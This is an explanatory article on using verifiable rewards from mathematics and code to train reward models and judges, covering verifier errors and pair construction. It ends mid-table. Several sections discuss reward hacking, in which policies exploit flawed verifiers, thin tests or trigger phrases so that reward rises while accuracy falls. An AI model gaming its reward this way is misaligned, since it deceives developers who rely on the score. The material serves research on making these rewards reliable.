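# Using checkable rewards from mathematics and code to train general reward models

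## Two kinds of reward and why one might improve the other

In the last stage of building a large language model, developers usually train it by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to prompts, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number, and the training algorithm changes the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The scoring procedure depends on the task. A program can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run code against tests. No program can do the same for a short story, or for advice to someone thinking of leaving a job. For such tasks, developers train another model on people's preferences between answers and use that model to score the answers.

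A learned reward model can score answers to nearly any task, but its scores are estimates, and heavy training on them pushes the model being trained towards answers whose scores are too high. Scores checked by a program are usually right but are available only for some tasks, such as mathematics and code. Researchers have therefore tried to use these checked scores to build better reward models, hoping that the improvement will carry over to tasks that no program can check.

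### A reinforcement learning step

The *policy* is the language model being trained. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability to every possible answer y, and it writes an answer by sampling from that distribution. The *reward* is the number that the scoring procedure gives the answer. In each training step, the policy samples answers to a batch of prompts, the scorer rates them, and the algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to raise or lower the probability of each answer in proportion to its *advantage*, which is how far its reward is above or below a baseline. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) separates two design choices in this step. The source of the reward determines what counts as a good answer, and the optimiser determines how to estimate advantages and how far the policy may move in one update.

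Many recipes also subtract a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model, often the one from before reinforcement learning began. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability and grows as their probabilities become more different.

### The verifiable reward

A *verifier* is a program, or sometimes a model, that decides whether an answer is correct. In the simplest case the prompt comes with a reference answer, and the reward is

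r = 1 if the final answer matches the reference, and r = 0 otherwise.

A set of tests replaces the reference for code, and a proof checker such as Lean replaces it for formal proofs. Training a policy on such rewards is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR).

The formula ignores everything before the final answer, so a right number reached through faulty steps earns 1 and an otherwise sound solution with a slip in its last line earns 0. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out that choosing to reward final answers is itself a decision about what the designer wants. If the designer cares about valid reasoning, they argue, the verifier makes a mistake when it rewards a right number reached through faulty steps.

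### The preference reward

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) starts with people choosing the better of two answers to a prompt. Each comparison is a data point called a *preference pair*. In the usual sequence, as described in *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024), developers fine-tune a language model on example answers and fit a *reward model* to the comparisons. They then train the fine-tuned model, now called the policy, against the reward model's scores, with a KL penalty.

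To get from comparisons to scores, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score s, and that

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(s_A − s_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The probability is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when the gap is 1, and 95% when the gap is 3. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters to make the choices people made as probable as possible under this formula. The loss on a single pair is −log sigmoid(s_winner − s_loser), which is 0.31 if the model scores the winner one point higher than the loser and 1.31 if it scores the winner one point lower.

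The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score changes no prediction. A score of 4 therefore means nothing on its own, whereas a verifiable reward of 1 means "correct" on every problem. Anyone who adds the two together has to account for this mismatch.

Reward models come in two forms. A *scalar reward model* is a language model with an extra layer that outputs only a number. A *judge*, or generative reward model, is a language model that can write out its reasoning before it gives a score or names the better answer. Reasoning first can make a judge much more accurate. Mahan and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter model that had not been trained to judge on a general set of preference pairs. It agreed with the labels 52% of the time when it gave its verdict directly and 68% when it reasoned first. Reward models that they had trained on the same kind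 of pairs reached 73% to 74%.

### Group-relative advantages

The advantage needs a baseline. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), commonly trains a separate value model to predict the reward, and that model may be as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced *group relative policy optimisation*, or GRPO, which dispenses with it. For each prompt the policy draws a group of answers, the scorer gives them rewards r_1 to r_G, and the advantage of answer i is

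A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

If two of eight attempts at a problem are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is +2.65, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the problem.

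GRPO works just as well with scores from a reward model. Subtracting the mean removes the arbitrary constant that Bradley–Terry leaves in those scores. Dividing by the standard deviation can cause problems, however, because eight stories whose scores differ by hundredths of a point produce advantages as large as eight whose scores differ by several points. When the answers are nearly equal in quality, the reward model's small errors can therefore steer the update.

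### How the field got here

Researchers used checked answers to train reward models before they commonly used them to reward policies directly. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) sampled 100 solutions to each of 7,500 school mathematics problems, marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer alone, and trained a model to predict the mark. They called this model a verifier, but it is a reward model in the sense used here. Picking the highest-scoring of 100 attempts helped about as much as making the language model 30 times larger. Performance began to fall beyond 400 attempts, which they attributed to wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. RLHF became the standard way to train assistants after OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022. *Tulu 3* (2024) then named RLVR, which replaces the reward model in RLHF with a checking function,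 and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) made the method popular.

### What each reward gets wrong

In the figures that Gupta and Joshi collect, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based mathematics checkers accept are correct. The checkers also reject some correct answers, often because they compare text and so treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different. They accept 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics, but only 35% to 58% on general science questions. Tests for code tend to make the opposite error and accept wrong answers. On 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, an automated attacker found a repair known to be wrong that still passed. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) attributes the success of RLVR in mathematics and code to verifiers that are exact by construction, but these figures suggest that "exact" describes the answers mathematics checkers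 accept better than it describes software tests.

The larger limit is that checkers cover little of what makes a text good. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) gathered 317 million human judgements on 2.8 million texts in seven fields, from code submissions to jokes. They compared how well a set of programs predicted those judgements with how well a language model did after training on the texts. The programs recovered between 13% and 80% of what the model could predict, depending on the task. These figures somewhat overstate what checkers cover, because the programs included surface measures such as length as well as tests of correctness. Even on a question-and-answer site for mathematics, correctness checks hardly predicted which answer the questioner would accept. Given one accepted and one rejected answer, they ranked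 the accepted one higher at most 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Criteria expressed in words, such as whether the argument avoids jumps, did so about 65% of the time.

A reward model can take in all of this, at least in principle, since it learns from whatever moved people to choose. Its weakness shows under pressure. *Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward without improving what the designer wanted to measure. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, produced the classic measurement of it. Human labels were too expensive, so they let a large reward model stand in for human opinion, had it label 100,000 comparisons, and trained smaller reward models on the labels. Then they optimised policies against the small models. The stand-in's score first rose and later fell, even as the small models' scores went on climbing. For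 reinforcement learning the stand-in's score followed the curve

R(d) = d (α − β log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, α reflects the early gain, and β reflects how quickly further optimisation eats into it. Larger reward models and more comparisons both softened the fall.

However, adding more comparisons helps slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived and then tested a rule by which the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed for the policy. If this rule holds, going from 2,000 comparisons to 2 million raises the achievable gain by less than 40%. An unlimited supply of cheap labels would therefore help, but would not transform a reward model by itself. Checked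 labels would also have to bring something else, such as greater accuracy or a better way of judging.

Verifiers can be hacked too. GRPO reinforces whatever the verifier accepts, so the policy will learn to produce wrong answers that reliably pass. A good mathematics checker accepts few such answers, but a model of human taste may reward many bad ones.

### The problem, and three possible remedies

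An *open-ended task* has no reference answer and no test, so the reward model limits how good a policy trained on it can become. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with different reward models, using prompts from real conversations. The policy's score on a creative-writing benchmark rose from 33.3 to 50.9 and 57.9 with two scalar reward models, and to 61.9 with a judge. Good preference data is also scarce outside English. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) had to build a preference set in Hindi, Telugu, Tamil and Malayalam before it could extend training beyond tasks with checkable answers. Another model labelled the set's 98,327 pairs, and nobody has validated the resulting judge against the preferences of people who speak those languages.

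Verifiable rewards could help in three ways.

Checkable rewards could supply labels for training a general reward model. A developer samples several solutions to a problem, runs the checker, and pairs a correct solution with an incorrect one. A reward model can train on these pairs alongside human comparisons, and no person has to judge them. Developers can keep adding labels after the policy's own training starts. Kimi K2's developers, for example, used checked answers to keep updating the critic that scored the Chinese open-weight model's open-ended work. The labels directly teach correctness, and whether a reward model learns anything broader from them has to be tested.

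Checkable rewards can also train a model to judge. *JURIST* (2026) trains a small judge to choose among candidate programs. Running the programs against tests shows which choice was right, so the judge can earn a verifiable reward for its verdict, whatever the quality of the candidates. Reinforcement learning here changes the judge instead of the policy, and improves the judge's written reasoning. The approach is somewhat plausible because reasoning before the verdict already helped the untrained judge in Mahan and colleagues' experiment. However, a "verifiable" reward can still depend on opinion, because a developer can check a judge's verdict against any stored label, including a person's preference between two poems.

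Finally, policy training can use the verifier alongside the reward model, either on different prompts, as in DeepSeek-R1, or on the same answer. This limits the damage the reward model's errors can do but leaves the reward model unchanged. Adding the two scores does not clearly help. In *Tulu 3*, the verifiable reward alone gave better results on school mathematics than the verifiable reward plus a reward model's score, and the combination made average performance across benchmarks noisier.

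### Transfer to the policy and transfer to the judge

*Transfer* is improvement on one kind of task caused by training on another. In this field, the word can mean that a policy trained on checked mathematics also writes better essays, or that a judge trained on checked mathematics also ranks essays better. These claims need different evidence because either could be true without the other.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested the claim about policies. They trained the same 4-billion-parameter base model on 5,000 prompts at a time, varying only the prompts and the reward. Training on mathematics with a verifier raised its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended requests, from 4.3% to 29.9%, while training on chat prompts with a reward model raised it to 61.2%. The two policies scored almost the same on a standard mathematics test, 79.2% and 79.8%.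 The gain from mathematics training shows some transfer to the policy, though part of it may only reflect a raw base model learning to answer requests. The experiment trained no judges on checked answers, so it provides no evidence about transfer to the judge.

To test that claim, researchers could train a judge on verdicts about mathematics or code and then compare its rankings of essays or advice with people's choices. The judge might have some success, because following an argument line by line, noticing contradictions and discounting a confident tone are useful in grading both proofs and policy memos. But it might also miss part of what people prefer. Spangher and colleagues found that even written criteria failed to capture between 15% and 39% of the predictable preference in humour, creative writing and peer review. Putting more weight on those criteria made their preference models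 lose more of the part the criteria didn't capture.

A better judge does not automatically produce a better policy. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges, with and without written reasoning, to imitate a larger one. The two kinds scored similarly on a fixed test. When they supplied the reward for training a policy, however, the results differed sharply, and policies learned to exploit both kinds. A higher score on a benchmark for judges is therefore weak evidence that a judge will train a better policy.

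## Turning checked answers into training data for a reward model

A verifier marks one answer at a time, while a reward model trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt. These pairs are easy to make by matching answers that passed with answers that failed. However, verifiers make mistakes, and even an accurate mark indicates only whether an answer is correct.

### Building the pairs

The developer takes problems with reference answers or tests and samples several attempts at each, usually from the policy. The verifier marks each attempt as a pass or a failure, and every pass can be paired with every failure on the same problem. If k of n attempts pass, there are k(n − k) pairs, so eight attempts with three passes give 3 × 5 = 15 pairs. The training data for J1, a judge trained by reinforcement learning, includes mathematics pairs made this way.

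Problems of moderate difficulty give the most pairs. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, eight attempts yield 56p(1 − p) pairs on average, which is 14 when p is 50% and fewer than 3 when p is 5%. Problems that the policy always or never solves yield none. The 15 pairs in the example come from only eight marks, so they are not independent evidence. If one of the three passes was marked wrongly, five pairs are mislabeled.

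In *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs*, Dokmeci, Wu and colleagues (2025) sampled five attempts per problem and kept the problems with two or three correct. With ordinary sampling, about 30% of 3,610 problems met this criterion. For each one, they paired the correct answer and the incorrect answer that an existing reward model scored highest. A convincing wrong answer makes a better training example than an obviously bad one. When they prompted the model to reflect before answering, its wrong answers were often repetitive and badly reasoned, and one of the training methods became unstable on the resulting pairs.

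Researchers have used the pairs to train a policy directly, with direct preference optimisation (DPO) and similar methods. DPO applies the Bradley–Terry loss without a separate reward model. An answer's score is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under a reference copy. Many experiments on pair construction use DPO because it takes little compute, so their results concern policies and apply to reward models only by analogy.

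Correct and incorrect attempts also differ in ways that have nothing to do with correctness. A failed attempt may have run on until it hit the length limit, or left out the box where the checker looks for the final answer. A reward model will fit whatever separates the two groups, and length is easier to learn than mathematical correctness. Developers can drop truncated attempts, match the two answers in each pair for length, and put both into the same format. Gupta and Joshi cite a result that shows how much surface features can affect process reward models, which score each step of a solution. After a policy had trained against one of these models, 43% of its gain in reward disappeared when the experimenters rephrased its answers.

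How many attempts to draw is partly a statistical question. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, analysed the common recipe of drawing N answers and labelling the best one as preferred. In the simplest version the rejected answer is a fresh draw from the same model. Let u be the fraction of the model's answers that a given answer beats. If no single answer is very probable, their result implies that a reward model with unlimited data learns the score

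s = (N − 1) log u + constant.

The learned ranking is therefore right for any N, but a larger N widens the gaps between scores. The gap between an answer at the 90th percentile and one at the median is 0.59 when N is 2 and 4.1 when N is 8. With N = 8, the preferred answer comes from the top half 99.6% of the time, so the data contain almost no comparisons between two below-median answers. Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when generating answers is the bottleneck. Labelling answers with a checker adds little work beyond generating them, so a small N fits their advice here.

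A pass-or-fail verifier cannot rank two failed answers, so the reward model's training pairs never rank a solution with one mistake in its last line above a wrong guess.

In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how much the correctness label matters. They sampled solutions to 3,500 mathematics problems from a 4-billion-parameter model and built four sets of pairs, covering every combination of correct and incorrect for the preferred and rejected answers. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on each set with DPO. Accuracy in mathematics rose from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, depending on the set. The usual pairs, which prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one, raised accuracy the most, but the reversed pairs also raised it.

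Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the useful signal comes from the quality of the reasoning. In a further experiment, they had another model grade the solutions and chose 5,000 pairs in which the preferred solution's steps followed from one another much better than the rejected solution's. Training on these matched or beat training on all 16,500 pairs. A reward model that fits reversed labels ranks answers backwards, so the finding about reversed labels cannot hold for reward models in the same form. The finding about reasoning may well carry over, which suggests choosing pairs by more than the final answer.

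### What a pass establishes

The four common kinds of verifier give different guarantees.

| Verifier | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Answer matching | The final answer agrees with the reference | Whether the reasoning is valid and the reference is right |
| Unit tests | The program gives the expected output on the tested inputs | What it does on all other inputs |
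| Formal proof checker | The proof establishes the formal statement | Whether the formal statement captures the intended problem |
| Model-based verifier | Another model judged the answer correct | Whether that model made a mistake or fell for a trick |

The results of answer matching depend heavily on how the checker is configured. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers. The auditor rewrote reference answers in mathematically equivalent forms, and the configurations accepted between 54% and 95% of them. One checker also accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or larger, presumably because it tolerated small relative errors.

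A language model can recognise correct answers written in unusual ways, but it also accepts more wrong answers than a rule-based checker does. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no incorrect ones. A language model rejected 16.2% of the correct answers and accepted 33.6% of the incorrect ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) combines the two by having a small language model re-examine the answers that a rule rejected. According to Gupta and Joshi, policies trained with this method and real verifiers scored 1.2 to 2.8 points higher than with the rule alone. They also report that xVerify, a trained verifier far more accurate than a standard rule-based checker, improved the resulting policy by only 0.8 points. Re-examining rejected answers might help pair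 construction more than it helps policy training, because any correct answers among them would otherwise appear in the data as examples of bad work.

Formal proof seems to offer the strongest guarantee, since the proof checker Lean verifies every step. The weak point is translating the original problem into a formal statement. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that produced 4,833 findings across five Lean benchmarks, including statements that were trivially true and statements that nobody could prove. When one system automatically translated answers into Lean and then proved them, 84.5% of the answers it accepted were correct.

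Reference answers can be wrong too. Gupta and Joshi report that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a widely used set of programming problems, are wrong. Such errors matter more when the policy is strong. In *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, October 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics right. The graders at first marked several of these correct answers wrong because the human solutions contained mistakes. If a model and an answer key are each wrong on 2% of problems, the key is wrong in about half of their disagreements. A developer who labels every disagreement as a failure by the model would then train the reward model to prefer errors on many of the problems where its judgement matters most.

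### From error rates to false labels

How many labels are false depends on how often the policy solves problems, as well as on the verifier's error rates. Suppose a verifier accepts 98% of correct answers and 5% of incorrect ones, and the policy solves 30% of problems. Out of 1,000 attempts, 300 are correct, and 294 of those pass. Of the 700 incorrect attempts, 35 also pass, so 294 of the 329 accepted answers, or about 89%, are correct. If the policy solves only 5% of problems, 49 correct attempts and about 48 incorrect ones pass, so only 51% of accepted answers are correct.

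In both cases, more than 99% of the rejected answers are incorrect. On the hard problems, nearly half of the pairs therefore rank one wrong answer above another. Lowering the false-accept rate from 5% to 1% would raise the share of accepted answers that are correct from 51% to 84%. Accepting the 2% of correct answers that are now rejected would hardly change that share.

Strict checkers cause the opposite problem on easy problems, where many of the answers they reject are correct. Suppose a checker accepts 86% of correct answers and no incorrect ones, and the policy solves 80% of problems. Out of 1,000 attempts, the checker rejects 200 incorrect answers and 112 correct ones, so 36% of the rejected answers are correct. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected answers in which 38.5% were correct. Training pairs built from such rejections would teach a reward model to give unusual notation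 lower scores. Moderately difficult problems therefore have a second advantage, because they limit both kinds of false label.

The harm done by false labels depends on whether the errors follow a pattern. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, the verifier in the first example ranks them in the right order with probability 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.931 and in the wrong order with probability 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001. Otherwise it gives both the same mark and they form no pair. The difference between the two probabilities, 0.93, equals the rate at which the verifier accepts correct answers minus the rate at which it accepts incorrect ones. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) calls this difference J and derives how it affects policy training. When J is above zero, random errors mainly slow learning down. At zero the policy learns nothing, and below zero it gets worse. Experiments on programming tasks with artificial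 noise reproduced the boundary at zero.

If the verifier's errors are random, pairs of two wrong answers dilute the data and bring the reward model's scores closer together, but they don't train it to prefer any particular kind of wrong answer. If the verifier always passes answers that open with a certain confident phrase, every such pair favours the answer with that phrase, and the reward model learns to give the phrase higher scores.

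Experiments on policies show how large the difference can be. In results that Gupta and Joshi collect, a 7-billion-parameter policy scored 72.0% on MATH-500 when the reward was reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. In another experiment, on arithmetic, the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. A reward model trains on a fixed set of pairs, so its training does not search for such a trigger. But if the model has learned to reward one, a policy that later trains against it can find it.

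The errors in those experiments were artificial. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied errors that occur naturally in MBPP, a set of short Python tasks with about three tests each. An extended version has about 105 tests per task. Zhang trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 tasks, using either the original tests or only the extra tests as the reward, with five random seeds for each. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points, but the model trained with them scored only 0.2 points lower on new tasks than the model trained with the extra tests.

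Zhang then examined all 2,821 programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. About 48% were actually wrong, compared with 45% and 63% for two other model families. The extra tests were not reliable for the rest, so the larger suite can't be treated as the truth either.

The policy does not seem to have learned to exploit the thin tests. The rate of false passes was at its long-run level from the first steps, and the untrained model made the same mistakes. This is reassuring about short runs with small policies, but less so for building pairs, because each false pass becomes an example of preferred code even if the rate never grows. Zhang's most useful result for building pairs is that sampling 16 programs per task before training predicted which tasks would reward wrong code (rank correlation 0.80), so a developer can repair or drop those tasks first.

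Longer training can make accepted errors more common. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) defines p as the share of the policy's answers that the verifier accepts and q as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, so true accuracy is p(1 − q). If p rises from 50% to 70% while q rises from 10% to 40%, the reward rises by 20 points but accuracy falls from 45% to 42%. The paper shows that q grows when the updates that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct answers. Errors already present also push q up, and this effect strengthens as q rises. A developer who keeps collecting pairs from the policy may therefore get worse pairs over time, even if the verifier stays the same.

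Moya and colleagues also prove that the problem cannot be detected from the verifier's own marks. When a verifier accepts a set of answers, the training record is the same whether all of them are correct or some are wrong, so more samples from the same verifier don't help. The proof applies to a monitor with no other source of information about correctness. A mathematician or a capable model that reads the solutions has another source, so their checks count as an audit, though a fallible one. Moya and colleagues designed a correction that uses audited answers to push down accepted errors without also pushing down correct answers. In a test on a language model, it reversed a run in which reward was rising while accuracy fell. People constructing pairs can use a simpler version of the idea by checking a random sample of accepted answers by some independent means, and doing so again whenever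 the policy changes much.

### How well reward models recognise correct answers

Reward models trained mainly on human preferences already recognise many correct answers. Dokmeci and colleagues tested several leading ones on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. They had each reward model score a model's answer and the reference solution. The best, Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward from 2024, scored an incorrect answer above the reference in 3.1% of cases, and in 2.8% on a harder set. These rates seem to be shares of all answers, including correct ones. The 8-billion-parameter model they used solves about three quarters of GSM8K, so the rate among its incorrect answers would be about one in eight. The comparison may also make the reward model look more accurate than it is, since reference solutions have a tidier style than typical attempts.

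Reward models can also reject correct answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a test of AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, as a verifier with a pass mark. It accepted only 2.0% of incorrect answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Ranking answers well does not guarantee a usable pass mark. Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero, so a pass mark that suits one problem may be far too high for another.

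Verifiable labels would be most useful if a reward model could learn from problems people can check and then judge problems they cannot. Sun and colleagues tested this in mathematics in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024). They trained reward models on the easier levels of a competition benchmark and used them to score solutions at the harder levels. The scores helped in choosing among many attempts and in training a policy. The models are old now, and the hard problems were of the same general kind as the easy ones.

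In a more recent study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a language model marked answers without seeing a reference answer. It wrongly rejected 0.6% of correct answers in the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% in the hardest. As the model writing the answers grew stronger, the share of incorrect answers that the marker caught fell from 68% to 17%. Nobody had trained the marker on easy problems for this purpose, so the result does not contradict Sun and colleagues. But it means that accuracy on the problems that supplied the labels is a poor predictor of accuracy on harder ones.

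### What correctness labels leave out: the case of code

Code is useful for studying how much a reward model learns from correctness alone, because programmers also care about qualities that ordinary tests don't measure. *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) introduces a benchmark of about 8,900 pairs of programs in eight programming languages. The programs in each pair differ in one of five respects: functional correctness, speed, memory use, readability and maintainability, or security. Some pairs came from existing datasets and others from changes programmers made to public GitHub projects. Several language models had to agree that each GitHub change served a single purpose.

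They ran more than 50 reward models on the benchmark, including their own. Most did reasonably well on correctness and poorly on everything else. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each of a selection of these models ranked correctly, where guessing would score 50.

| Reward model | Correctness | Speed | Memory | Readability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B (mathematics) | 80 | 56 | 57 | 57 | 55 |
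| AceCodeRM-32B (test results) | 74 | 58 | 40 | 46 | 50 |
| CodeScaler-8B (test results) | 87 | 61 | 72 | 73 | 73 |
| Athene-RM-70B (general preferences) | 88 | 67 | 77 | 75 | 78 |
| Themis-RM-8B, correctness pairs only | 90 | 59 | 70 | 62 | 76 |
| Themis-RM-8B, pairs for all five criteria | 92 | 84 | 92 | 86 | 93 |

Paul and colleagues found that reward models for mathematics did better than average at judging whether algorithmic programs were correct, but no better than average on other code judgments. Most models judged correctness much less accurately for bug fixes from real projects than for solutions to programming contests. Most also failed to tell a program that passes nearly all the tests from one that passes all of them. Training on pass-or-fail pairs could explain part of that weakness, since the pairs don't show how badly a program failed.

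The two Themis rows allow the cleanest comparison because they share a base model and training method. The version trained only on correctness pairs scored 90% on correctness but 59% on speed and 62% on readability. Adding pairs for the other criteria raised speed to 84% and readability to 86%, and correctness also rose slightly. In this comparison, correctness labels alone were a poor substitute for labels on the other criteria.

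Paul and colleagues trained a separate model on each of five criteria (correctness, speed, memory, readability and security), tested it on the other four, and found that some skill carried over. Among models not trained on the criterion being tested, the correctness model was the best at judging readability and security and the worst at judging speed. They conclude that correctness transfers to the other criteria better than the reverse, but the raw scores do not clearly support this. Models trained on one of the other criteria ranked 70% to 79% of correctness pairs properly, while the correctness model managed 59% to 76% on the other criteria. Because the criteria differ in difficulty, these scores cannot show which direction transfers better.

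Even the 59% to 76% may overstate what the correctness labels contributed. The full Themis recipe begins with training on about 110,000 general preference pairs, and if the correctness-only version also went through that stage, some of its skill came from there. CodeScaler raises the same doubt, because it was trained on test results yet scored within four points of Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a general preference model of the same size, on every criterion.

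The full Themis model's scores may also overstate how well it judges code. Many of its training pairs came from GitHub changes that the team had selected and labelled in the same way as the test pairs, though from different projects and dates. The model may therefore have learned patterns specific to this procedure as well as the qualities it was meant to judge. For memory use, the procedure supplied 252 of the 289 test pairs. Themis-RM-8B and CodeScaler-8B performed about equally well at choosing the correct solutions among 40 attempts at contest problems, a test that did not involve this procedure.

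Checked pairs can be mixed with other kinds in one training run, with the criterion for each pair stated in the prompt. Stating the criterion raised the reward model's average accuracy from 87.9% to 89.8%. Merging five separately trained models into one gave an average of only 77.1%. Paul and colleagues suspect this is because Bradley–Terry scores have an arbitrary scale, which can differ between models. Training a single model on all the pairs avoids this problem.

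Within code, it is fairly clear that a reward model trained on labels for correctness alone judges correctness well but is unreliable on nearly everything else. This includes speed and security, even though they are technical properties of the same programs. Tact in a letter or pace in a story has less to do with passing a test, so it would be surprising if correctness pairs taught the model more about those.

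### Reward models from mathematical text without labels

If a reward model improves on general tasks after training on checked mathematics, some of the improvement may come from exposure to mathematical text rather than from the checking. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, trained reward models on mathematical web pages with no labels from people, programs or other models. They cut the text into chunks and split each chunk into a passage and its continuation. For each passage, the true continuation counts as the preferred answer, and the continuations of the other passages in the batch count as rejected answers. A batch of 32 passages gives 32 × 31 = 992 comparisons.

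The loss is the Bradley–Terry loss plus a penalty on large scores. Without the penalty, the scores drifted. As the unpenalised reward model chose from more answers, the accuracy of its choices peaked early and eventually fell below that of a random choice.

Training used 11 million tokens of text, which is very little for a language model. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark of general preference judgements, a 3-billion-parameter model gained up to 7.7 points. It gained 16.1 points on mathematics, 5.4 on safety and 7.4 on the remaining subjects. These are the highest gains reached during training, so they somewhat overstate the improvement. The model's overall score was still only about 36 out of 100.

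Difficult comparisons mattered here too. Cutting the text mid-sentence gave the 7.7-point gain, while cutting only at the ends of sentences gave a gain of 0.8 points. Fan and colleagues explain that the mid-sentence method kept more neighbouring chunks of the same page in a batch. The rejected continuations were therefore on the right topic, so the model could not rule them out by topic alone.

A 3-billion-parameter policy improved from 26.8% to 42.0% on competition mathematics when trained with a larger reward model of this kind, with 7 billion parameters. In the control, which used the same reward model before any training on web text, when its scoring layer was still random, the policy reached 39.9%, so most of the improvement did not come from what the reward model had learned. Gupta and Joshi describe a related effect in which purely random rewards improved one family of models, and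 researchers still disagree about the cause.

The method looks more useful as preparation for training on human preferences. When Fan and colleagues then trained the 3-billion-parameter reward model on ordinary human preference pairs, its RewardBench 2 score rose by 10.4 points, compared with 6.5 points when the same training started from the plain base model. The method used no verifier, so these gains are a baseline for work with checked answers. Researchers can credit the checking only if a reward model trained on checked answers outperforms one trained on the same mathematics without correctness labels.

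## Training a judge by rewarding correct verdicts

Developers usually use labelled pairs of answers to fit a reward model's scores. They can also ask a judge model which answer in a pair is better, let it write out its reasoning, and reward it if its choice matches the label. The judge then learns by the same method as a policy learning mathematics, and the developer needs only the labels, not examples of good evaluations.

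The label can come from a verifier, a person's choice, or a procedure that deliberately makes one answer worse. Research teams call the reward verifiable in all three cases.

### One training step

The judge is now the model that GRPO updates. Given a prompt and two answers, it writes eight evaluations, each ending in a verdict. If six verdicts are right, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right verdict gets an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. The update applies to each whole evaluation, including the reasoning, although the reward depends only on the verdict.

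Guessing is a bigger problem here than in mathematics, because a policy that guesses at a competition problem is almost never right, while a judge that guesses between two answers is right half the time. Suppose that four of the eight evaluations found the mistake in the worse answer, and that the other four guessed and were right twice. Two of the six rewarded evaluations then contain reasoning unrelated to the correct verdict. Training can still work, because the four guesses have an average advantage of −0.58, while the evaluations that found the mistake each get +0.58. But if the judge cannot tell the two answers apart at all, every verdict is a guess and the update is noise.

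### J1's training pairs

In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained judges this way on 22,000 pairs of answers without human preference labels. They took 5,000 prompts from MATH, a collection of competition problems. For each of these prompts, the worse answer was a sampled solution whose final answer did not match the reference.

The other 17,000 prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. These prompts have no reference answers, so the team produced the worse answer by having a language model rewrite the user's request into a somewhat different one and answer that instead. If the user had asked for a packing list for a week's hiking, for example, the altered request might be for a week at the beach. The resulting list could be good for the beach and still be a worse answer to the original request.

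The team trained two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and sampled five evaluations for each input. Judges often favour an answer because of its position, so the training data included each pair of answers in both orders. The reward was 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one.

The trained judges typically set out criteria, drafted a reference answer, compared the two answers and rechecked them for errors. Whitehouse and colleagues describe these as habits that the judges learned. But the prompt told the judges to state their criteria, compare the answers in detail and write a reference answer where that would help, so training may have made them better at following these instructions without teaching them much that was new.

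### Benchmarks for judges

The benchmarks used to test J1 all consist of pairs of answers in which one is known to be better, but they differ in how the better answer was determined.

| Benchmark | Pairs | Basis for the label |
|---|---|---|
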